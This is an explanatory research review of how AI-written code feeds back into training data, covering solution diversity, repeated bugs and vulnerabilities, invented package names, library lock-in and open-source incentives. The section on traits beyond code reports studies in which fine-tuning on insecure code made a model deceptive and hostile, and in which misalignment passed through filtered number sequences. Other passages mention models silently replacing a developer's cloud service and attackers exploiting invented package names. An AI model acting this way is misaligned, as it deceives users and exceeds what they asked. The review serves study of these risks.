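Model-written programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance would predict, as human ones do, but neither group is consistently worse. The mixed pairs did best in both rows, which suggests that people and models tend to make different mistakes. On a third problem, programs from the commercial models failed more than a fifth of the time on 98 of the 99 inputs, possibly because the problem required an exact output format. Human programmers had much less trouble with those inputs. The three problems are small and well known, so the effects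 may not be the same size in large projects.

This matters for training because all the models' code goes into the same public corpus. If different models had unrelated habits, each would put back some of what the others left out. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* describes a test in which researchers trained groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 small text models for ten rounds. After each round, they pooled the group's output and divided it among the members as training data for the next. A single model trained on everything did best in the first rounds but deteriorated more later. The best group size grew with the number of rounds, and groups kept their advantage over a single model when a tenth of each round's data was fresh.

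The effective-number formula can measure variety among models as well as algorithms. Applying it to Amplifying's weekly counts of agents' public pull requests, most of them from Claude Code, gives roughly two effective sources. The agents' habits overlap, so the real variety is probably lower.

### Programmers' own solutions since 2022

Models could also make people's code more alike. The best evidence comes from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) analysed 61,565 Python programs that contestants published there between 2019 and mid-2026. The programs increasingly used the same random seed, a number that makes a program's random choices repeatable and whose value rarely matters. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel, rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT came out to 91.9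 percent by May 2026.

Burtch then left out the seeds and compared programs within each competition, first by their tokens and then with a code-search model that places programs close together if they do similar things. In a check with artificial examples, the search model grouped programs by method even when their variable names differed. After ChatGPT's release, the contestants' wording converged, as variable names, data loading and plotting became more alike. Their approaches, including their choice of machine-learning algorithm, did not converge.

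The result also held for contestants who had competed before ChatGPT, so newcomers do not explain it. Burtch attributes it to people specifying the method they want and leaving the rest to the model. But Kaggle rewards contestants for finding something others missed, and someone fixing a routine bug at work has less reason to care about the method. Competitions with more AI-written comments also showed a slight convergence in approach, about half as large as the convergence in wording.

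The evidence from GitHub is weaker. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) reports that the average difference in naming style between new repositories in one programming language fell by about 20 percent from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, and that it also fell in Java and Go. The repositories grew more alike, but their style did not necessarily move closer to that of AI-written code. *code_transformed* (2025) does find a shift in that direction, as single-letter variable names and names ending in digits, which most models avoid, became rarer. But a growing share of GitHub code is itself AI-written, so neither result shows that people changed how they write code.

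Students can carry a model's coding choices almost directly into their own programs. In a programming course described in *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026), over 80 percent of students reused AI-written code with little or no change. The assignment supplied a code skeleton, so their programs would have been fairly similar anyway.

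### Whether AI-written training data is the cause

No study appears to have increased the share of AI-written code in a code model's training data, kept everything else fixed, and measured how varied the model's correct solutions are. Researchers therefore can't yet attribute the narrow range of models' solutions to AI-written training data, and two other causes have better support.

Models learn from much the same human code and favour its most popular methods, which would make them alike even if no AI-written code had ever been published. Post-training then strengthens some of these preferences. The timing is also evidence against AI-written training data as the cause. The instruction-tuned version of StarCoder2 was already repetitive, although the model was trained on code from no later than September 2023, when AI-written code was still a small part of the total.

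A few results show that training on model-written data can make a model's output less varied. Fujii and colleagues' model picked up the naming conventions of the rewritten code it trained on, and Vu and colleagues' two text models became more alike when they trained on each other's output. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* finds that one family of models lost the most diversity on questions about values, and attributes this to training on answers from only two other models. In these cases, researchers chose or generated the data, and it made up a larger share of the training data than the AI-written code that ends up there incidentally today.

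A lab could run a partial test by having its existing pre-trained models from successive years, before any post-training, solve the same problems at the same temperature. If later models wrote fewer distinct correct solutions, their training data would be the likely reason. The lab would then have to separate the effect of AI-written code it had collected incidentally from the effect of synthetic data it had added.

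### Losing poor solutions and losing rare ones

Less variety can mean better code. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet with human programmers on 100 easy Codeforces problems. The models used fewer algorithms, but their programs were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human submission. Their correct programs also ran faster and used less memory, so some of the missing variety was just slow code.

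The effective number doesn't distinguish this kind of loss from a harmful one. Suppose 20 people write programs to find duplicate lines in a file. Twelve load the file into memory and look up each line in a table. Six use a much slower method, comparing every line with every other. Two sort the file on disk and compare neighbouring lines, which works even when the file is too large for memory. The effective number is 2.5. If a model reproduced this mix without the slow version, the effective number would fall to 1.5. Without the disk version, it would fall only to 1.9, although that would be the worse loss.

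Whether a rare solution is useful depends on conditions that ordinary tests leave out, such as a very large file or an old machine. Studies of variety in code have so far mostly compared correct solutions without checking which ones do best under such conditions. A better study would run every distinct solution under many of these conditions and count the solutions that are best in at least one.

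Some evidence suggests that the variety people add has practical value. On the 3n+1 problem, human programs were wrong more often than the commercial models' programs, but pairing a human program with a model's protected better against errors than pairing two model programs. In Burtch's data, competitions with more similar entries also had larger drops in score between the public leaderboard, which contestants can see as they work, and the final one, which uses hidden data. Burtch treats this as an association, since other differences between competitions could explain it.

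## Whether bugs and insecure patterns spread

A model's mistakes can become common in the same way as its naming habits. For the loop to make a flaw more frequent, models have to write it, it has to stay in public repositories until a crawler arrives, and later models have to learn it. Each stage can dilute the flaw or concentrate it:

growth per generation = (flaw's rate in models' output / its rate in their training data) × (survival of flawed code / survival of other code)

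The first fraction is the amplification factor. The second measures how well tests, reviewers and later repairs remove the flaw. If their product is below 1, the flaw becomes rarer even without new human-written code.

### Flaw rates, with and without a human comparison

The first warnings came from tests of GitHub Copilot. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave it tasks that programmers can easily solve in an insecure way, and about 40 percent of its answers were vulnerable. They did not compare it with people doing the same tasks. Two later experiments compared programmers with and without an AI assistant, and their results differed. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, while Sandoval and colleagues found no such drop in security.

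Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, studied published code files whose comments credited an AI tool, nearly always ChatGPT. They collected the files in February 2024 and scanned 7,703 of them with CodeQL, a program that searches source code for known types of weakness. CodeQL found at least one weakness in 12.1 percent of the files. The rate was 16 to 19 percent for Python, depending on the AI tool, and at most about 7 percent for TypeScript. They scanned no human-written files for comparison, so the result can't show whether ChatGPT's code was worse than what its users would have written themselves.

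In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,600 commits signed by AI tools in 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They ran automatic checkers on each changed file before and after the commit to find the problems it had added or removed. About 9 percent of the commits added at least one problem. Nine in ten problems were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. Only 1.7 percent of the commits added a security problem. The researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 86 percent were real.

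The commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but added about 1.5 security problems for every one they removed. Growing projects usually gain flaws whoever writes the code, so this doesn't show that AI tools are worse than people. Liu and colleagues left out a human comparison because many unsigned commits also contain AI-written code.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compares pull requests that five agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 with human pull requests from the same period in projects that also used agents. Kraishan used text patterns to search the added lines for eight kinds of weakness, such as a password written into the code. The patterns matched in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. The two groups had about the same number of matches per line of code.

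Claude Code was the exception, with a match in 9.5 percent of its pull requests. But that is only about 23 matching pull requests, and its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so each had more chances to contain a flaw. People may also give agents simpler tasks, which would make the agents' code look safer by comparison. Some of the human pull requests probably contain unlabeled AI code, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

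Mao and colleagues reduced this last problem by taking their human code from before each project's first known AI commit and matching it to the AI-written code by language, length and place in the project. The differences were small across more than 50 measures, and the security gap depended on the programming language.

Security tests of the newest agents give much worse results. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading agents 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security, and hidden tests then attacked the code. The agents' code worked on 74 to 91 percent of the tasks, but even the best agent, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that both worked and withstood the attacks on only 25.1 percent. Kimi K3 wrote an import tool that passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security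 tests, because it used a file reader that lets an uploaded file create any kind of object.

The agents did best at avoiding memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list, because careful programmers check for these anyway. They almost never protected private information, since that requires knowing who is allowed to see it, which the instructions did not specify. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised the success rate by 16 to 22 percentage points for three of the four agents retested.

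The benchmark has no human comparison group, and its design makes a fair one hard to create. Each task comes from a place where developers had already made the mistake, so the original human code would have failed every task. Among the public vulnerabilities, the researchers also favored those with the most demanding fixes. The benchmark shows that agents often repeat mistakes that people made, but not how often agents make them in ordinary work. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that benchmark studies of AI code typically lack a matched human baseline.

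| Study | Code examined | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Tippe | 7,703 files crediting an AI tool | None | 12.1% of files have a known weakness |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,600 signed commits | None | 1.7% of commits add a security problem |
| Wu and colleagues | Six agents on 450 tasks | None | Best agent's code works and is secure on 25.1% of tasks |
| Kraishan | Pull requests from five agents | Same projects, same months | Weakness in 2.9% of agents' pull requests, 4.6% of human ones |
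| Mao and colleagues | Code crediting an AI tool | Same projects, before their first known AI commit | Small differences that vary by language |

The most alarming numbers come from studies that did not compare AI-written code with human code. The two studies that did found them about equally secure, at least for weaknesses that automatic tools can detect. No study in the table tracks the flaw rate of all public code from year to year, which would most directly test whether the loop is raising it.

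### Survival and repair

Of the 464,900 AI-introduced problems that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7 percent were still in the latest version of the project. The share was between 19 and 28 percent for every age group, including problems more than nine months old. So problems that disappear seem to do so early, and the rest tend to stay. A problem counts as gone if someone fixed it, but also if someone deleted or rewrote the file, and probably if it was on a branch that nobody merged.

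A snapshot crawl like The Stack v3 would collect roughly a quarter of these problems. The effect on later models depends most on whether flawed code disappears faster than sound code, and the study did not follow the sound code. Human mistakes can also last a long time. *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research in which developers took around 240 days to fix simple one-statement bugs in popular Java projects.

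Maintainers revert, or undo, some AI agents' changes more often than people's and other agents' changes less often. Kraishan found that maintainers reverted 11.5 percent of merged human pull requests within 90 days, compared with 6.1 percent of Codex's and 14.5 percent of those from Devin, another commercial agent. The other three agents' rates were close to the human rate. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million repositories, reports that maintainers reverted Claude Code's commits 32 percent less often than human ones, but those of OpenHands, an open-source agent, 34 percent more often.

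The census found revert rates of only 1 or 2 percent. Kraishan's rates are much higher, probably because they include any revert that later touched the same file. Both studies suggest that the choice of agent matters more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. The census also traced more than 60 million bug fixes to earlier changes and found no sign that agents' commits caused more than their share of bugs.

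Human review is becoming a weaker check on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. People still formally reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without detected AI use, and somewhat fewer of those with it. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for pull requests with detected AI use and to 46 percent for the others.

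For accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell below 30 percent. AI projects may have adopted agents earlier than most, so the change elsewhere could be smaller. AI reviewers, whose comments aren't included in the counts, may also catch some flaws that people now miss. If they don't, flawed code will survive almost as often as sound code, and the second fraction in the formula will move towards 1.

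AI tools also remove flaws. In the census, 55.4 percent of Claude Code's commits had messages that mentioned fixing a bug, 1.32 times the share for human commits in the same projects. Liu and colleagues describe a project where Copilot wrote a command in a way that can let attackers run their own commands, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed the flaw. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) examines agents' part in fixing publicly reported vulnerabilities, and notes that a project's use of an agent does not prove that the agent wrote a particular fix.

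These repairs also enter training data. A model trained on edits could learn what the mistake looks like and how to correct it. But full-file histories may still contain the flawed version alongside the repaired one.

### Models that repeat known bugs

Code models can reproduce a known bug more often than its fix. Jesse and colleagues tested this with 16,899 one-statement bugs that developers had made in Java projects and later corrected. They gave each model the code before the bug, let it continue, and checked whether it wrote the bug or the fix word for word. The largest version of Codex wrote the bug 4,452 times and the fix 2,267 times, and its other answers matched neither. Developers had fixed all of the bugs by February 2019, before OpenAI collected Codex's training data, so the corrected code was already public.

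The ratio of repeated bugs to fixes varied with the model and the prompt. In the CodeGen family, it fell from 1.94 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the largest. Adding an automatically written comment above the line lowered Codex's ratio from 1.96 to 1.03. The bugs that Codex repeated had also lasted longer in their original projects, with a median of 265 commits before the fix, compared with 106 for those where it wrote the fix. We would expect this if models reproduce what they have seen most often, since a long-lived bug has more time to end up in copies of the project.

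Codex wrote the bug in 66 percent of the cases where it wrote either the buggy or the correct version, a ratio of two to one. The amplification factor is that percentage divided by the bug's share of the copies in the training data. The factor would be 1.3 if the training data contained both versions equally often, 1 if the bug made up two thirds of the copies, and 2 if it made up one third. OpenAI has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can tell which is right. The bugs were also all in places where people had made mistakes, so the surrounding code may make the mistake more likely.

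*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test of seven models on 546 bugs from Defects4J, a well-known public collection of real Java bugs. The models wrote lines that resembled the bug about as often as lines that resembled the fix. In the main results, about 40 percent of the buggy lines the models wrote exactly matched the historical bug (44 percent in the abstract). For GPT-4o, the share was 83 percent. GPT-4o wrote the exact bug 152 times and the exact fix 151 times. Because Defects4J is public, its bugs may be more common in training data than ordinary ones. The researchers compared text rather than running the code, but their method matched manual labels on a sample 84 percent of the time.

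These models are old, but newer ones do the same. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often rebuilt the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. It sometimes replaced a strict check with a looser one. Of the six agents, Claude Fable 5 produced the most word-for-word copies. The agents had no internet access, so they must have learned the flawed code in training.

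### An amplification factor for hard-coded passwords

The available data allow a rough estimate of the amplification factor for one common flaw, writing a password or access key directly into the code, where anyone who can read the code can steal it. Kraishan found this flaw in 0.9 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.2 percent of human ones from the same projects. If human pull requests are a fair stand-in for the models' training data, the amplification factor is 0.9 / 2.2, or about 0.4, with a margin of error from roughly 0.25 to 0.6.

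This factor describes published code, so it already includes some of the effect of developers removing passwords before the pull request. Claude Code's rate was 3.3 percent, which gives a factor of 1.5, though it rests on only about eight pull requests, and much longer ones than people write. The recursion from the section on model-collapse theory gives the level at which the flaw would settle, as a multiple of its rate in human code:

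| Amplification factor | 90% fresh data | 60% fresh data | 30% fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (all five agents together) | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 1.5 (Claude Code alone) | 1.06 | 1.50 | Keeps growing |

If the factor of 0.4 holds, the loop makes hard-coded passwords rarer, and more so as AI writes more of the data. With a factor of 1.5, they would become slightly more common at today's likely share of fresh data, but would increase without limit once that share fell below a third. The difference matters because Claude Code opens most of the public pull requests that agents make. A larger sample of its work, matched with human changes of the same length, would show which factor is more accurate.

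In Kraishan's data, none of the eight weaknesses was reliably more common in agents' code than in people's. But these are well-known mistakes that simple pattern matching can find, and labs can easily train against them. Agents' code could compare worse on subtle bugs, such as passing the wrong variable to a function, which automatic checkers usually miss.

### Flaws that agents copy from the project around them

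A flaw can also spread without retraining. Agents read existing files to learn a project's conventions, and *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested whether they also copy its mistakes. Agents got the same task in two versions of a project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was not.

In 20 tasks from real C and C++ projects, coding agents wrote secure code less often when similar code nearby was insecure. The average drop across five models was 35 percentage points, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91 to 42 percent. In a second set of 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application next to finished ones that they did not need to read, and the drop when the finished ones were insecure was only about 8 points. The effect in everyday work is probably smaller than 35 points, because the tasks in the first set all involved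 a known vulnerability and had similar code nearby.

The agents found the flaw 70 percent of the time when asked to review their own insecure code. When they were asked how they had written it, 77 percent of their answers described following similar code elsewhere in the project. A warning not to copy bugs made the agents copy less of the insecure code, but also less of the secure code. The agents seem able to recognize these flaws but don't look for them while imitating a project's style.

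This copying affects the training loop because it happens before the code is crawled. One old mistake in a project can become five, in files too different for near-duplicate removal to catch. Copying can also help a project. In the web applications, agents wrote secure code more often when the neighboring code was secure than when there was no neighboring code, so fixing an old flaw can prevent new ones.

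### Packages that don't exist

Models may make mistakes that hardly exist in human code, such as telling a developer to install a package (a bundle of reusable code from a public registry) that nobody has published. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript. On average, at least 5 percent of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with almost 22 percent for open models.

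The researchers then repeated 500 of the prompts that had produced invented names, ten times each. In 43 percent of cases the same invented name came back every time, and in 39 percent it never did. About four in five of the names came up in the output of only one model. Attackers can exploit the repetition by publishing a harmful package under a name that a model often invents.

Human code contains almost no invented names, so the usual amplification factor does not apply to the first generation. Suppose instead that each new model invents a certain name at rate i, in addition to repeating it as often as it appears in the training data. With a fresh share h, the name's rate in the output settles at:

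rate = i / h

The loop raises the rate by 11 percent if 90 percent of the data is fresh, and by 67 percent if 60 percent is fresh. In practice, the increase should be smaller because a program that needs a missing package fails the first time someone runs it, and agents that run their code will usually notice. This protection disappears once an attacker publishes a package under the invented name. The program then runs, passes its tests if the package does what the code expects, and can enter the next training set as working code.

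### Traits that go beyond code

Training on flawed code can affect a model's behavior outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaw. Afterwards the model usually wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of these questions, while the original model never did.

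A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same kind of insecure code when users had said they needed it for a computer security class. So insecure code alone did not cause the change. The model that did change seems to have learned that it was the sort of assistant that secretly harms its users, and then behaved that way in other situations.

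Ordinary pre-training is very different from the experiment, in which every example was insecure. Only 1.7 percent of the commits that Liu and colleagues studied added a security problem, and most of those were probably accidents. Pre-training also mixes this code with much other data, and labs shape the assistant's character later, in post-training. A lab runs a greater risk when it fine-tunes a finished model on a small set of generated code that it tested to see whether it worked but not whether it was secure.

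In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any output that wasn't just numbers, they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the original model, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal in more than 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent. The trait also spread when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. A teacher that had become misaligned after being trained on insecure code passed on some of its misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

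The effect largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. If two models start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on the teacher's output provably moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. The signal seems to lie in statistical details specific to the shared parameters, so a filter that looks for suspicious content can't remove it.

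This condition rarely holds for AI code that enters training data incidentally. Labs normally pre-train a new model from new random parameters, so it shares no starting point with the models that wrote the public code, even those made by the same company. Public code also mixes the output of many models with code written by people, while each student in the experiment learned from one teacher. The condition does hold when a lab has a model write synthetic training data and then fine-tunes the same model, or another built on the same base, on that data. Tests of the synthetic code would confirm that it works but would not detect the trait.

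## Whether languages, libraries and design habits become entrenched

Using the most popular web framework doesn't make a program fail its tests, so popular tools and habits can spread with little to stop them as models train on AI-written code. The concern is that models choose common tools, developers accept them, and the next model's training data contains more of them. Researchers have measured models' preference for common tools several times, but they know much less about how often developers accept those choices. Nobody seems to have shown that a tool's growing share of the training data strengthens the next model's preference for it.

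### How a default can lock out a better tool

Models' default design choices can vary very little. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) tested four coding agents from two companies on web services where no existing code showed which of two designs to follow. The test covered six such decisions, including whether to write identifiers as numbers and whether to name data fields in snake_case, as in `user_name`. The agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs.

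Most of these choices are harmless, and a shared convention makes unfamiliar code easier to read. A fixed default matters more when one option is better. Suppose an old library and a new one do the same job, and the model always offers whichever is more common in its training data. A share d of new projects accept the model's offer. In the other projects, developers choose for themselves, and a share q of them pick the new library. Then:

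new library's share of new projects = (1 − d) × q

Suppose a model always offers the more common of two libraries, and 90 percent of the developers who choose for themselves prefer the new one. If 30 percent of projects accept the model's offer, the new library gets 63 percent of new projects and eventually becomes the default. If 50 percent accept it, the new library gets 45 percent, so it never becomes the more common one and the model never offers it. The tipping point is at about 44 percent. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many projects accept the model's offer, and real models don't choose by popularity alone.

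A library released after a model's training cutoff starts further behind, because the training data contains no code that uses it. The next model's training data will include some, but it will also include many years of code that uses the old library. If a million files already use the old library, and over the next year 120,000 new files use it and 80,000 use its new rival, the rival has 40 percent of the new files but only about 7 percent of the total. The decline of Stack Overflow adds to the disadvantage.

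### Which tools models choose

The most detailed test comes from Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. They gave eight models 525 Python tasks that did not name a library, and also asked for the first version of five larger projects. Across the tasks, each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries, and the same three came top for all eight. For comparison, more than 7,000 Python libraries had over 100,000 downloads in July 2025. The researchers then looked for rivals that were gaining stars on GitHub faster than the models' usual choices:

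| Job | Models' usual choice | Share | Faster-growing rival | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | pandas (2010) | 58% of tasks | Polars (2020) | None |
| Charts | Matplotlib (2011) | 57% of tasks | Plotly (2013) | One task |
| Web server | Flask (2010) | 88% of answers | FastAPI (2018) | 9% of answers |
| Distributed computing | Dask (2015) | 52% of answers | Ray (2016) | 16% of answers |

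The competing tools had all been released before the models' training data ended, so the cutoff can't explain the gap. The models had probably seen much more code that used the older tools. But GitHub stars measure how much attention a tool gets rather than how good it is, and pandas is a reasonable choice for many of these tasks.

The models' use of unneeded libraries is clearer evidence of habit. They used NumPy, a library for numerical work, on 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. A reference solution is only one good answer, and the prompt told the models to use some external library. Still, Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they changed that instruction.

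To test which programming languages the models chose, the researchers described five projects where speed or control over memory matters, such as a trading platform that must react quickly. Python is usually a poor fit for such work, but it was the most common choice in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project (58 percent). No model ever chose Rust, a fast language designed to prevent memory errors.

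The models could often name a better option. When the researchers asked them to rank the best languages for the same projects, the top recommendation matched the language the model mostly used in only 7 of the 40 combinations. A developer who asks which language suits a project before asking for the code may get a better program.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may choose better. Their preferences also varied. Claude 3.5 Sonnet used FastAPI slightly more often than Flask, and used Python for only 7 percent of its trading platforms. The study doesn't show that AI-written training data caused the preferences. For most of GitHub's history, Python was not its most used language, so Twist and colleagues suspect that labs put extra Python into their training data or favored it in post-training.

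Bias can also come from sources other than popularity. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) examines whether models steer developers towards their own maker's products. It describes earlier work in which models favored particular cloud companies and sometimes replaced the service in a developer's existing code without being asked. If such a bias reached public code, other companies' models could learn it from their training data.

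### TypeScript's rise to first place

If models' defaults decided which languages people use, Python should have pulled ahead. Instead, TypeScript became the most used language on GitHub in August 2025. TypeScript is JavaScript with types, which are labels that state what kind of data each variable holds and let a compiler catch mismatches before the program runs. GitHub ranks languages by the number of people who contribute code in them, and TypeScript led Python by about 42,000. The table is based on the gains and growth rates that GitHub published:

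| Language | Contributors, August 2024 | Contributors, August 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypeScript | 1.58 million | 2.64 million | 67% |
| Python | 1.74 million | 2.59 million | 49% |
| JavaScript | 1.72 million | 2.15 million | 25% |
| TypeScript and JavaScript together | 3.30 million | 4.79 million | 45% |

GitHub gives two reasons for TypeScript's rise. Stricter types help AI-assisted development because a compiler can catch some of a model's mistakes, and popular web frameworks now create new projects in TypeScript by default. GitHub's *How AI is reshaping developer choice (and Octoverse data proves it)* emphasizes the role of AI and argues that developers come to associate certain technologies with convenience and keep returning to them.

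The figures fit the framework explanation at least as well. TypeScript and JavaScript together grew slightly more slowly than Python, so people switching from JavaScript probably account for much of TypeScript's gain. The combined figure double-counts people who used both languages. GitHub describes the change as the end of a decade-long move towards typed JavaScript, which began well before coding assistants.

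Java and C# are also typed, but they grew by 21 and 22 percent, more slowly than JavaScript. If types were the main reason people who code with AI choose a language, both should have grown quickly too. Their users are mostly in large companies, which change languages slowly, so this is only moderate evidence against the AI explanation. A better test would compare how fast projects moved to TypeScript before and after 2022.

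Whatever the cause, the leading language changed during a period of heavy AI use, which counts against a strong form of the entrenchment claim. This evidence is limited because TypeScript was already one of the largest languages, so models had trained on plenty of it. Small languages such as Typst, which is used to typeset documents, had the largest percentage gains. Typst's user base more than doubled, but only to about 3,600 developers, and a list of the fastest-growing languages leaves out small languages that stalled.

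### Structure, duplication and reuse

Models might also spread their own way of organizing a program. Mao and colleagues looked for such habits by comparing AI-written code with human code on 77 measures, matching the two by project and length. The AI-written code included 36,855 functions and similar units and 7,471 whole files.

The study found no reliable difference in the nesting of conditions or in how functions called one another. Many other structural differences were statistically reliable but small. The design of classes, which are templates that group data with the functions that act on it, also differed little. The largest gap the researchers highlighted was in C++, where human-written classes built on one another in slightly longer chains, but the averages differed by only about a fifth of the usual spread. No measure of class design differed reliably in Java. AI-written files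 had more comments than human-written files but a nearly identical share of blank lines.

Part of this similarity comes from comparing code of the same length, which hides some differences in complexity because longer functions usually contain more loops and branches. The comparison also would not show whether models write longer functions than people do for the same job. Most of the AI-written code was credited to general chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers had chosen to keep it, often after editing it. Agents that write whole features may have stronger habits.

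Mao and colleagues found that human-written code has about twice as many duplicated lines as AI-written code, which seems to conflict with another study of reuse. Nearly all of that duplication was between files, since repetition within a single file was rare in both groups. Their tool looks for matching text, so it mostly finds copied and pasted code.

In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked instead for new functions that did the same job as existing ones, even if the wording was different. They studied 617 pull requests to crewAI, an open-source framework for building agents. Like Burtch, they used a code-search model to compare every new function with every function already in the project. After removing functions that someone had only moved or renamed, they scored each pull request by its closest match, where 1 is the closest possible. Pull requests from agents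 averaged 0.29 and those from humans averaged 0.15.

The two results are compatible because people copy and paste, while agents tend to write a function again without finding out that the project already has one. If a bug turns up in the original, whoever fixes it may miss the rewritten version. Reviewers did not seem to mind, since in a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, their comments on agents' work were more neutral or positive than those on people's.

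The size of the effect is uncertain. The redundancy score comes from one project, and because it uses only the closest match, it tends to be higher for pull requests that add more functions. The average of 0.29 is far below what a true duplicate would score, so most of the agents' pull requests probably contain no serious repetition.

Rewritten functions could affect training more than pasted ones, because near-duplicate removal catches pasted code much better than new code with the same logic. A later model might therefore see many projects with several functions that do the same job, and learn to write code the same way. This is conjecture, since no one has measured whether newer models reuse existing code less than older ones do.

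### Naming styles over time

Names are easier to track than design, and several naming trends match the way models write code. *code_transformed* examined 22,074 repositories linked to scientific papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7 percent in early 2023 to 49.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Models use this style more than people do, and they also tend to use longer names, such as `max_length` instead of `ml`. Some of these trends began before code models were common, so models may only have sped them up. Fewer naming habits changed in C and C++. Measures of complexity showed no clear trend, which fits the small structural differences that Mao and colleagues found.

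*Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* suggests that models reinforce each language's existing habits rather than impose one style on all of them. It compares projects created in September 2025 whose commit messages mentioned an AI tool with projects whose messages did not. In Rust, where snake_case is standard, 77.9 percent of function names in the AI group used it, compared with 66.0 percent in the other group. In TypeScript, where camelCase (`maxLength`) is usual, the shares were 74.4 and 60.9 percent.

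Both gaps are a factor of about 1.2, but longer names may explain part of them. A one-word name such as `open` counts as neither snake_case nor camelCase, and function names in the AI group contained more words on average. Developers who mention AI in their commits may also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI.

Some local variety in naming has survived. In five of the six languages studied, projects had more similar naming when their owners had worked together or shared collaborators. This remained true in recent years, even as naming became more uniform overall. Collaborators therefore still seem to influence how people write code, although they may also write similarly because they work on similar things.

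### Who will write the next library

New tools can compete only if somebody creates and maintains them. In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) argue that AI weakens the incentives to do this work. Vibe coding means having an agent build software with little or no manual programming. They base their argument on an economic model rather than a measured fall in the number of open-source packages.

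In the model, a developer pays to build a package, learns how good it is, and publishes it if the expected rewards cover the cost of documenting and maintaining it. The rewards come from people who deal with the project directly, because they read its documentation, notice the paid products there, and add to the developer's reputation. Someone whose agent picks and installs the package benefits from it but brings the developer none of these rewards. If a share v of use goes through agents, the average reward per user falls to 1 − v times its former level.

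AI also lowers the cost of building new packages, which encourages developers to create more. With v = 0.7 and the paper's estimates for the other quantities, building costs fall by about 12 percent. That saving would keep developers creating packages at the old rate only if the reward per user fell by no more than 11 percent, but the reward falls by 70 percent. In the long run, the number of published packages drops to 30 percent of its old level. The paper's formulas then imply that users are about 36 percent worse off, despite having better tools.

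There is some evidence for the mechanism. Downloads of Tailwind CSS, a popular toolkit for styling web pages, have kept rising, but its creator reported in January 2026 that traffic to its documentation was down about 40 percent from early 2023 and revenue was down close to 80 percent. Koren and colleagues also cite a study that found ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about a quarter within six months.

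The model's weakest assumption is that all rewards depend on direct attention. Companies pay some maintainers to work on open-source projects, and foundations and support contracts fund others. This income would protect a project, but by the paper's calculation it would have to make up at least 84 percent of the total for people to keep creating packages at the old rate. One key estimate, of how easily users swap one package for another, comes from research on video games.

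GitHub's rapid growth is consistent with the model's short-run version, in which developers build with AI while users still deal with projects directly. In that version, developers create more projects, but the number good enough to publish as packages stays the same. The growth therefore does not refute the model, or show which version will hold later. Counting newly published packages that gain a steady base of users would be a better test.

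The model treats old and new packages alike, so it does not predict that established tools will win. It would if well-known projects attracted sponsors and contracts more easily, which seems likely. The paper suggests that AI companies could share revenue with maintainers according to how much their agents use each package, as music services pay artists. A new library would then earn money as soon as agents began using it, but it would still depend on agents choosing it.

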